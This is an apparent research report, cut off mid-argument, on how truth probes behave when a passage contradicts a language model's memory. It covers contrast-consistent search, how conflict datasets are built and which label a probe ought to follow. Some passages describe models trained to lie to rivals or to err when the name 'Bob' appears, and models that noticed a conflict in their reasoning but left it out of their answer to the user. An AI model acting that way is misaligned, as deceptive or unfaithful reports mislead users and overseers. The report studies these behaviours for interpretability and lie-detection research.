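# When a Passage Contradicts What a Language Model Knows: Knowledge Conflicts as a Test of Truth Probes

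## What a model remembers, what it reads, and how its activations are probed

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Its answer to a question can depend on its parametric knowledge, or memory for short, which is what it learned in training and can produce without any document in the prompt. The answer can also depend on the context, which is all the text in the prompt before the model's answer. Users and search tools often put documents there, and some of those documents contradict what the model learned. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) formalised the problem. In its opening example, the model is asked whom the United States fought in the First World War and is given a passage in which the country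 declares war on Taiwan, but it still answers Germany.

From here on, this report uses a simpler example. The model is given a passage containing the sentence "London is the capital and largest city of France," followed by the question "What is the capital of France?" London is the passage answer, the one the supplied document supports. The model answers Paris when asked the same question with no document, so Paris is the memory answer. This is a conflict item because the two answers differ. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) uses capital cities in much the same way, calling the two answers the "contextual answer" and the "parametric answer".

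In the France example the memory answer is also correct, so the example can't show whether a method follows memory or the truth. A memory answer is what a particular model produces unaided, and researchers have to find it by asking the model. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) did this for five sets of questions and kept those where the unaided answer clashed with the document. For Llama-2-7B, that was 54 per cent of the items in Natural Questions, a standard set, and 82 per cent in a set built on news stories. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, it was 15 per cent on trivia questions. Nobody had tampered with the documents, so in most of the clashes the model's memory was presumably wrong, and a method that followed it would not have followed the truth.

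### Activations and the residual stream

A model that answers "London" might not represent Paris at all at that moment, or it might still represent Paris while copying from the passage. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers look at the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer.

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a further step that works on each position separately. A layer adds its results to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer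 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Here, an activation is the value of that total at one token after one layer.

Llama-3.1-8B, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a fifty-token prompt yields about six and a half million numbers. Most truth probes use a single vector, usually the one at the last token of the statement. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the one that can gather information from everything before it. This complicates the France example, because the last token's vector can carry traces of the passage about London added together with whatever the weights supplied about Paris.

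### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The practice is older than ChatGPT: Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace its spread to work of the 2010s that tried to recover things like sentence length and syntactic category from a layer's activations. A linear probe is about the simplest version possible. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

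p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe learns only b and the list of weights w, which we can picture as an arrow in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along the arrow, the closer p comes to 1. When the data are true and false statements, researchers call w a truth direction. Despite the name, this means only that true and false statements separate along w in the data used to find it.

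To choose w, the supervised approach starts from statements that people have already labelled, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Logistic regression adjusts w and b step by step until p is as near 1 as the data allow for the true statements and as near 0 for the false ones. The difference of class means needs no fitting. One averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

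w = μ(true) − μ(false)

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a reason to prefer the cruder recipe, class means, to logistic regression. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression will tilt its direction away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated feature, because that best separates the training data. The tilted direction classifies well but no longer matches the one along which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each learned direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measuring how far the model's TRUE or FALSE judgment moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. With directions learned from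 sentences about cities, class means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap nearly closed, with 0.58 for class means and 0.55 for logistic regression.

The probes rank differently when judged only as classifiers. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate probes, ahead of the difference of means, and accuracy peaked in the middle layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that sorted clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

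High accuracy on simple statements is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, though. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of that form. But between layers 4 and 10, they got negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," almost exactly backwards, scoring the false ones above the true ones. A probe that responded to how strongly two place names are associated would produce the same pattern. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

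*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to offer one possible explanation of why a model that only predicts text would have a truth direction. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a network that detects which kind of text it is processing can predict the next words better. The toy network first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false. On this account, the direction exists because it helps with prediction, so it would not be surprising if the surrounding text affected it.

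These probes all learn from statements on which the truth, the model's memory and nearly every relevant document agree, such as "Paris is in France". Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot separate truth from related features such as "commonly believed". The London passage separates some of these features. A probe that tracks the model's memory will still favour Paris, one that tracks the passage will switch to London, and one that tracks the model's answer will favour whatever the model is about to output.

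### Contrast-consistent search

Training a supervised probe requires known answers, but people would most like a probe's help with questions whose answers nobody can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe a similar problem in ordinary training: a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and one trained on human ratings may output errors the raters cannot detect. They proposed searching, without labels, for a direction in the model's activations that has the properties truth must have. A knowledge conflict is a natural test of such a method. A model that could answer correctly is given a false statement, as it might be by a mistaken supervisor, but the experimenter knows both answers.

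Most of the label-free work discussed here starts from their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS uses contrast pairs, in which the same question or statement is completed once as true and once as false. In the running example, one half of a pair would be the passage followed by "Is London the capital of France? Yes", and the other half would be the same text ending in "No". CCS collects the last-token activation for each half, over many questions, without labels showing which half is correct.

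One half ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", a difference unrelated to truth. Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". Suppose, for illustration, that along some direction the "Yes" halves sit around 10 and the "No" halves around −10, and that being true adds 1 while being false subtracts 1. The "Yes" halves then lie at 11 or 9 and the "No" halves at −9 or −11. After subtraction, all the true halves lie at 1 and all the false ones at −1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this step as removing the syntactical difference between the two prompt templates. The step requires a mix of questions whose correct answers are "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" were always correct, every "Yes" half would lie at 11, and subtracting the average would remove the truth signal too.

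CCS then fits a linear probe that turns each half into a number between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the "No" half. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the gap between p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 0.1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04. The loss for the pair is the sum of the two terms, 0.05, and CCS minimises the average loss over all pairs.

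Either term alone can be minimised by a useless probe. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a consistency term of zero, and only the confidence term penalises it, by 0.25 per pair. A probe that always outputs 0 has a confidence term of zero but a consistency term of 1. After training, the probe's answer to a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here the average is 0.85, which counts as "Yes" because it is above one half.

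In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) advise against reading 0.85 as a degree of belief. On one dataset, the CCS outputs looked much more confident in the encoder of a question-answering model than in its decoder, yet accuracy was 52 per cent in the encoder and 98 per cent in the decoder. Fry and colleagues also show that the final answer depends only on which half of a pair lies further along w, not on where the pair as a whole lies.

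In 2022, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also ran a test similar to a knowledge conflict, in which they put a string of absurd answers before each question (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, for instance). This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. However, a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the models, so the drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy may have been due mostly to the odd format rather than the falsehoods.

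Later work has built on CCS and sometimes criticized it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS from thirty random starting points and found that its accuracy on one dataset of sentence pairs ranged from 49 to 90 per cent. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, compared probes on models they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. They fitted the probes on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with Bob. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 75 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, while CCS recovered 54 per cent.

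### The top principal component

Schouten and Bloem also tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. On five datasets where CCS does well, the confidence term alone still gave accuracies between 81 and 100 per cent, while the consistency term alone gave 60 to 70. Their explanation is that a probe can easily satisfy the consistency term by using a direction along which the activations hardly vary, because every output is then close to 0.5. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in contrast pairs truth is often one of these.

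If so, one could skip the loss and look for the variation directly, as Burns and colleagues had already tried. For each pair, they subtracted the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation. They then found the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component, and sorted the pairs by whether their differences fell above or below zero along it. This method scored 70.1 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for CCS.

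The method assumes that truth is what varies most between the halves. Schouten and Bloem give a case where this fails. On statements about cities, with activations read at the answer word, the top component classified 99 per cent correctly. Read one token later, at the full stop, it scored 51 per cent, which is about chance, while the second component scored 97. The information was still there, but something else varied more. When a passage contradicts the model's memory, that something else is probably whether a statement agrees with the passage, and label-free probes can end up detecting that instead of truth.

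### Which end means "true"

Neither method determines which end of its direction means "true". For a principal component, w and −w account for exactly the same variation. In CCS, a probe that gives a pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and so does the reversed probe, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. The original CCS formula is slightly asymmetric for pairs that do not sum to 1. Reversing 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, but this drop has nothing to do with truth. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric confidence term from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), which gives both versions a loss of 0.02.

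Mallen and colleagues call this the sign ambiguity and resolve it with a small labelled set, flipping the probe if it does worse than chance. Burns and colleagues described a way to resolve it without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, the sentence that joins them with "and" must be false, so the group it lands in is the false one. In their own evaluation, they scored the probe both ways round and kept the better score, which is generous to the probe. When Fry and colleagues also chose the sign by test accuracy, random directions averaged 64 per cent, compared with 71 for CCS, 73 for the top principal component and 87 for a probe trained with labels.

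If a dataset contains only conflict items, a passage-tracking probe outputs "Yes" for London whenever a memory-tracking probe outputs "No", and the two disagree in the same way on every other item. They can therefore be the same direction with opposite signs. If an experimenter chooses the sign by accuracy, the choice depends on whether London or Paris was labelled correct. The experimenter can avoid this by setting the sign on anchor items, which are questions where passage, memory and world agree, such as "Is Rome the capital of Italy?" after a passage that correctly gives Rome. The probe's output for London is then a finding about the probe, provided the direction that separates true from false on the anchor items is also the one the probe measures on the conflict items.

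## How passages that contradict a model's memory are made

The passage in the France example is a true passage about Paris with the name changed to London. Researchers need thousands of such passages, and their method of making them affects how often a model accepts the new answer. Some methods don't ensure that the passage contradicts anything the model remembers.

### Swapping one name for another

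Longpre and colleagues wrote software that makes the change automatically. It starts from a question q, its answer a, and a passage c that contains the answer. A program that recognises names checks whether the answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a location, and drops the question if it is none of these. The software then picks a substitute answer a′, replaces every mention of a in the passage, and records a′ as the new correct answer:

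(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

The question stays the same, but "correct" now means only that the passage supports the answer. A dataset made this way therefore labels London as the correct capital of France when the passage says it is.

The substitute can come from several sources, which Longpre and colleagues illustrate with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates.

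| Substitution | Source of the new answer | Saint Peter becomes | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | – | – | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |
| Popularity | Anything of the same type in Wikidata, a public database of facts, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
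| Alias | Another name for the same thing | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

Corpus substitution is the standard method. Type substitution inserts deliberately nonsensical answers to test whether a model will repeat them. Popularity substitution tests whether models accept famous names more readily than obscure ones. Alias substitution is a control that swaps two names for the same entity, such as Saint Peter and Simon Peter, so the new passage contradicts nothing. Still, the model that Longpre and colleagues tested gave an answer matching neither name at least 15 per cent of the time after alias substitution.

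Longpre and colleagues rated the passages themselves, reading 80 to 100 examples of each kind. They counted a passage as fluent if the new name fitted grammatically, and as correct if a reader looking for the answer picked out the substitute. With corpus substitution, the reader picked something else in 18 per cent of cases. Readers also missed the official answer in 9 per cent of the unedited passages, so perhaps half of the errors were there before the substitution.

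### The memorization ratio

To measure how often a model sticks to its memory, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions it had answered correctly with the unedited passage. They then gave it the edited passage and counted how often it produced the original answer, the substitute, or something else. The memorization ratio is

M = original / (original + substitute)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. Its memorization ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 29 per cent. A model that gave the original twice, the substitute five times and something else 93 times would have the same ratio, so it matters how many answers the ratio leaves out. In these experiments it left out a lot. After reading that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", for example, a model answered "the oiled bird". (The name means "the crazy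 chicken".)

The team used versions of T5, an older language model, that it had trained further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. Models trained on Natural Questions went back to the original answer up to 20 per cent of the time, and those trained on a set of news questions did so up to 75 per cent of the time. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio rose with model size, from below 15 per cent at 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent at 11 billion.

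These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The T5 models' training data included many of the test questions with their original answers. The models were also trained on passages from an imperfect search system, and those passages didn't always contain the answer. The worse the search system was, the higher the ratio. When Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. Much of the models' tendency to give the memorized answer therefore came from how they were trained.

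### The closed-book check

A model that answers correctly when given the unedited passage can read, but it may not have known the answer beforehand. On questions whose answers did not appear in the T5 training data, the memorization ratio was only 1.5 per cent, possibly because the model often had no memorized answer to give.

Later studies therefore first ask the model the question without a document, which researchers call closed-book question answering. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, count a fact as known if the model can answer correctly without context, and as unknown otherwise. They point out that an edited passage may not contradict the model when the fact is unknown, because the false answer may be the one the model already had. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a passage that replaces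 Canberra with Sydney agrees with its memory. If the model has no settled answer, the passage contradicts nothing, and following it is sensible.

Skipping the check can also make a probe look worse than it is. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, the small model Gemma-2b correctly answered 47 per cent of a set of questions about company founders when the prompt contained no misleading text. A probe that tracked Gemma's memory perfectly would differ from the true answer on about half of them. An experimenter who assumed that all the correct founders were in Gemma's memory would wrongly conclude that the probe did not track it.

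Experimenters can build a conflict item even when the model's answer from memory is wrong, as long as they record that answer. But to contradict something the model knows, they need a fairly strict check that it knows the correct answer. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) asked five models each of 142 candidate questions repeatedly and kept the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time.

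### Short false sentences

A swapped name sits in a whole paragraph of real text, so it is hard to tell what the model is responding to. Researchers who study the inner workings of models often use a single false sentence instead. Many of these sentences come from CounterFact, a 2022 dataset by Meng and colleagues that pairs the beginning of a sentence with a true and a false ending. For example, "Wallmerod, a town in" is paired with "Germany" and "Belgium".

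For *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu and colleagues turned these into prompts that first give the false sentence, after the word "Redefine", and then repeat its opening for the model to complete. They selected 10,000 items in which the true and false endings are each a single token and the model gives the true one when it has not seen the false sentence. Because either token would fill the same position, researchers can compare their probabilities directly and trace which parts of the network raise each one.

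The drawback is that a model can produce "Belgium" just by copying the word that followed "a town in" last time, without using any information about Wallmerod. Also, according to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), the subject of the sentence contains the correct answer in 62.3 per cent of items, as "Toyota Camry" contains the name of its maker. On those items, a model could also copy from the prompt the answer that is supposed to come from memory.

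The released dataset also shows why the closed-book check has to be redone for each model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that the true ending was the top prediction of Pythia 6.9B on 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts, but of GPT-2 small on only 5,179. For nearly half of the prompts, the false sentence therefore did not create the intended conflict with GPT-2 small's first choice. The replication made a new set for each model it tested.

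A single false sentence overrides most of the answers a base model (one trained only to predict text) would otherwise give from memory. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* tested the same facts with no misleading text, with one false sentence, and with a coherent false paragraph. Across six subjects, including capitals and book authors, Gemma-2b's average accuracy was 78.1 per cent with no conflict, 11.3 per cent after the false sentence, and 0.2 per cent after the paragraph. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 82.5, 25.9 and 0.2 per cent.

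### Passages written by a language model

Changing one name in a paragraph often makes it incoherent. If someone edits a paragraph about Washington, D.C. to make London the capital of the United States, the paragraph still mentions the Washington Monument, and a model can use such clues to recover the original name. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was why earlier models had so often seemed to answer from memory despite the passage. They had ChatGPT write whole passages from scratch, and the resulting dataset is known as ConflictQA.

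The researchers first asked the model under test each question without giving it a document, and had it write out the background that supported its answer. If the model said it didn't know, they dropped the question. Next they chose a different answer, usually another name of the same type, and had ChatGPT make up evidence for it. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, then checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, they showed the model under test its own background text and asked the question again. If its answer changed, they took this as a sign that the memory had not been firm and dropped the item. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, Llama-2-70B changed 2.3 per cent of its answers and Vicuna-33B changed 16.6 per cent.

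One of the finished passages says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It adds that the city is home to the royal palace and that the French government's website lists it as the capital.

Xie and colleagues also made swapped-name passages for comparison. The models often kept their memory answers when given these, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2, although the prompt told them to use the passage. They nearly always switched when given the written passages. When all the evidence contradicted the model's memory, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7 per cent (Vicuna-7B) and 15.8 per cent (PaLM2), with GPT-4 at 8.9 per cent. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of answers followed memory in the 2021 study, while 96 per cent followed the passage in the 2023 study. But the two studies used very different models, so the comparison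 within Xie and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that coherence matters.

The more coherent passages give less control over what a probe responds to. The London passage contains one false claim, while the Néma passage contains several, and a probe could be responding to any of them. ConflictQA also keeps questions that the model got wrong. On PopQA, 50.8 per cent of GPT-4's closed-book answers were correct and 48.7 per cent were wrong. In one example, the memory answer names Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the "conflicting" passage correctly names Otto Preminger. Such items are useful for telling memory apart from truth, but only if one analyses them separately. The stored memory answers also go out of date. Luo and colleagues note that those in their copy came from GPT-4 at the time, and that newer models may answer differently.

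Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, separated cases where a model's memory was correct from cases where it was wrong. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 18 per cent when its memory was correct and 51 per cent when it was wrong. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overrate themselves. The generalisation is shaky because only one of the other seven models, LLaMA2 13B, also had a higher ratio on those questions when its memory was wrong. The two cases also used different evidence, since the passages were false when the model's memory was correct and true when it was wrong.

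Fakepedia, a collection of false encyclopedia paragraphs, gives the experimenter more control over the facts. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, started with 27,610 facts and kept the 5,327 that GPT2-XL completed correctly. For each fact, they chose the four false answers of the right type to which GPT2-XL assigned the lowest probability, and had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph around each one. One paragraph says that Nintendo developed the iPhone operating system iOS 8. Annotators read a sample of 100 paragraphs and found that only 79 per cent supported the false fact and not the true one. After automatic filtering, 6,090 paragraphs remained, and the figure for a new sample was 97 per cent. A second version of the dataset requires the model to infer the false fact. For example, one paragraph says that Yahoo makes a games console's software, then adds that the iPod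 Nano has the same manufacturer.

Monea and colleagues repeated the closed-book check on every model, and each chose the true answer over the false one at least 94 per cent of the time on the basic version. This is a lenient test, since a model that guesses between two options will be right half the time. With the paragraph in the prompt but no instruction to rely on it, Mistral-7B chose the passage answer 90 per cent of the time and Llama-2-70B 73 per cent, but Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 Turbo chose it only 1 per cent of the time. A fluent paragraph is therefore not always enough to make a model give the passage answer. Monea and colleagues had deliberately picked the least likely answers, and a model may well reject the claim that iOS 8 is Nintendo's, however smoothly the paragraph reads. The format of the question also matters. When Llama-2-7B had to complete a sentence instead of choosing between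 two options, it gave the passage answer 59 per cent of the time.

*Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models* (2023) takes its false passages from a model's own mistakes. The model generates a passage and an answer for each trivia question, which then go through filters meant to remove true answers and answers that the passage does not support. This left 19,327 examples. Some of the remaining answers are correct, because the official answers to those questions had gone out of date since the trivia set was released.

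### Contradictions nobody planted

All of these passages are artificial, and people rarely come across a document that states that Néma is the capital of France. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* avoids this problem by using unedited documents. With these, the models rarely kept their answers from memory, though their memory still had some effect on how well they read the document.

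In that study, the real documents always contained the correct answer, so a probe that followed the passage would look like one that detected truth. When names are swapped and the model knows the original fact, as in the France example, a probe that followed the model's memory would also look like one that detected truth. An experimenter needs some items of each kind to tell whether a probe follows the passage, memory or truth.

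Other real contradictions are between documents. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for answers to unambiguous questions and found that about 25 per cent of the questions returned results with different answers. The material is realistic, but people have to label it, and they don't always agree. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 examples, their agreement with the annotators on whether there was a conflict was only moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The dataset also doesn't include what any model remembers, so researchers need to test the model on the questions without the documents before using them as conflict items.

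*Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that require a model to search and use tools. It selects tasks on which the model is confidently wrong, by asking for an answer without documents and then having the model verify it. The conflict arises when the search turns up the correct answer. The paper also includes planted conflicts, each matched with a control that has the same question and the same number of passages but no conflict. These controls can serve as anchor items if the model knows the answer.

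### How recent models respond

Luo and colleagues tried to make planted falsehoods as plausible as real mistakes. They took exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and had a language model pick the most believable wrong option. Another model then wrote a document supporting that option, without being told whether it was right. One question describes a man with a stab wound who needs fluid drained from around his heart. The document recommends draining the space around his lungs instead and cites medical references. The researchers used the same procedure on the right option to produce a true document for comparison. Models occasionally reported a conflict with the true documents too, perhaps because those documents contained other errors.

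The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. We consider only multiple-choice questions that all five could answer unaided. Most responses followed the false document on the new questions and on ConflictQA, but not on FaithEval, an older set whose passages argue for blatantly false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory most often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a similar result for GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on questions that require its own knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when it read highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

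Only about a third of the responses in Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test pointed out the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the answer from memory. But Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. So in some cases, a model had detected that the document contradicted its memory but still gave the document's answer.

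## "The passage says so" and "it is so": two labels for one sentence

To train or score a truth probe, an experimenter marks each sentence true or false. On a conflict item there is more than one way to do this. Given a question, a passage, a model and a candidate answer:

- The passage label is "true" if the passage supports the candidate as the answer.
- The world label is "true" if the candidate is in fact the correct answer.
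- The memory label is "true" if the model gives the candidate as its answer with no document in the prompt.

For the capital of France and the London passage, the labels come out like this:

| Candidate | Passage label | World label | Memory label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | false | true | true |
| London | true | false | false |
| Rome | false | false | false |

If Paris and London are the only answers tested, a passage-tracking probe with its sign reversed looks just like a memory-tracking one. Adding Rome distinguishes them, because the reversed probe would score both Paris and Rome as true, while a memory-tracking probe would score only Paris that way.

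The world and memory labels differ when the model is wrong. If a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and is then given a passage that correctly names Canberra, the claim "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true by the passage and world labels and false by the memory label.

The memory label is hard to determine because a question without a document is still a prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model can base its response on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so no wording can completely remove the influence of context. The usual remedy is to ask several times. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask about each fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent,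 they record that the model has no belief about that fact.

### When the training data cannot tell the labels apart

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between labels in the training data "perfect aliasing" and shows how it can affect a result. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be detecting either one.

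Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on rival conversations. The same probe must score 0.994 against the answer the game calls for, because reversing every label turns a score of a into 1 − a, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the bit was still readable. But this probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival ones, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

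Passing a test on ally conversations didn't show which label a probe had learned either. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained under different system prompts both classified ally conversations perfectly, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France", where all three labels agree, is in the same position as the ally-trained probe. Its training does not determine what it will output after the London passage. An experimenter must decide which label the probe should follow before calling that output right or wrong.

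### The argument for the stored fact

1. People want a truth probe because they can't rely on the model's output, which may repeat somebody's mistake.
2. A model that answers London after reading the London passage is repeating a mistake of this kind, and a probe that also favours London only tells the user what was in the passage.
3. When a model can answer a question unaided, its memory is more likely to be right than a passage that contradicts it.
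4. The stored answer is still readable from the activations after the model has processed the passage.

So a truth probe ought to report the stored fact.

Burns and colleagues gave the first premise as their reason for looking inside models. The third is true by construction when researchers swap names in passages about facts the model knows, but it is often false for unedited documents, as the Llama-2-7B figures at the start of this report suggest. The fourth has to be tested by experiment.

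Ren and colleagues' account of belief gives the argument some further support. They say a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also use this fact elsewhere, for instance when someone asks for directions from the south of France to the capital. By that standard, a model that answers "London" to one question but still gives directions to Paris hasn't changed its belief.

### The argument for what the context establishes

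1. Many sentences are true or false only relative to a situation, and the context supplies the situation.
2. A document is evidence, and a reasonable reader revises their beliefs on new evidence.
3. The probe reads activations that the model computed after the passage, so it measures a state that already takes the passage into account.
4. Unless something suggests otherwise, a document is a better guide to its own subject than memory is.

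So a truth probe ought to report what the context establishes.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of the first premise in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They tell the model that it is looking at a picture, give it the description "Four children are playing in some water", and probe the sentence "The children are wet." The model has no fact about these children in its memory, so it can judge the sentence only by the description. The third premise is weaker than it sounds, since a reader can take a passage into account and reject it. The fourth contradicts the third premise of the other argument. Both are claims about how reliable a source is, and each is true on some datasets.

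### Five hard cases

A news report newer than a model's training data is more likely to be right than the model's memory. If a model trained up to 2025 reads that a country elected a new president in 2026, its memory is probably out of date. Ren and colleagues avoid such reports when testing for lies. Where possible they set their prompts in years that the training data covers, and they leave out claims that "new evidence suggests" something, because a model might reasonably change its belief.

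The context is also the better guide when a passage corrects a false memory. If a model remembers Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe that tracked its memory would mark the passage's correct sentence about Canberra as false.

Another passage, about Paris, Texas, states that Paris has about 25,000 inhabitants. A program that compared this number with the model's closed-book answer would record a conflict, although neither is wrong. The sentence "Paris has about 25,000 inhabitants" has no world label until someone identifies which Paris it is about, and here the passage shows that it is the one in Texas.

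The statement about the children in the picture is an example of something the model never learned, so it has no memory label. A probe that has to choose between true and false will still label it one or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probing methods rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes, which allows "neither" as an answer.

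In these four cases, a probe that followed the passage would be right, while one that followed the model's memory would be wrong or have nothing to follow. But if a novel makes London the capital of France, most readers would agree that this is true in the story and false in reality. The London passage is false, like the novel, but presents itself as fact, like the news report.

### True in the story, and accepted for the moment

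*Truth in fiction* (Lewis, 1978) resolves the apparent contradiction in the novel by adding an operator that speakers often leave out, "in such-and-such fiction". "In the novel, London is the capital of France" is true, and the same sentence without the operator is false. On Lewis's analysis, a sentence is true in a fiction if, among the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact, it is true in those most like ours (or most like the world as the author's community believed it to be).

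The second condition brings in much that the text leaves out. Even if the novel never mentions Marseille, the city is still on the Mediterranean in the novel. *Fictional truth* defends a related rule, the Reality Principle, against a series of counterexamples. Under this rule, something is true in a fiction if it would have been true had the fiction's primary truths been true. Truth according to a text therefore depends on both the text and general knowledge. According to the London passage, the Eiffel Tower is presumably still in Paris, so it is no longer in the capital. A probe that only detected whether words had appeared in the passage would miss this.

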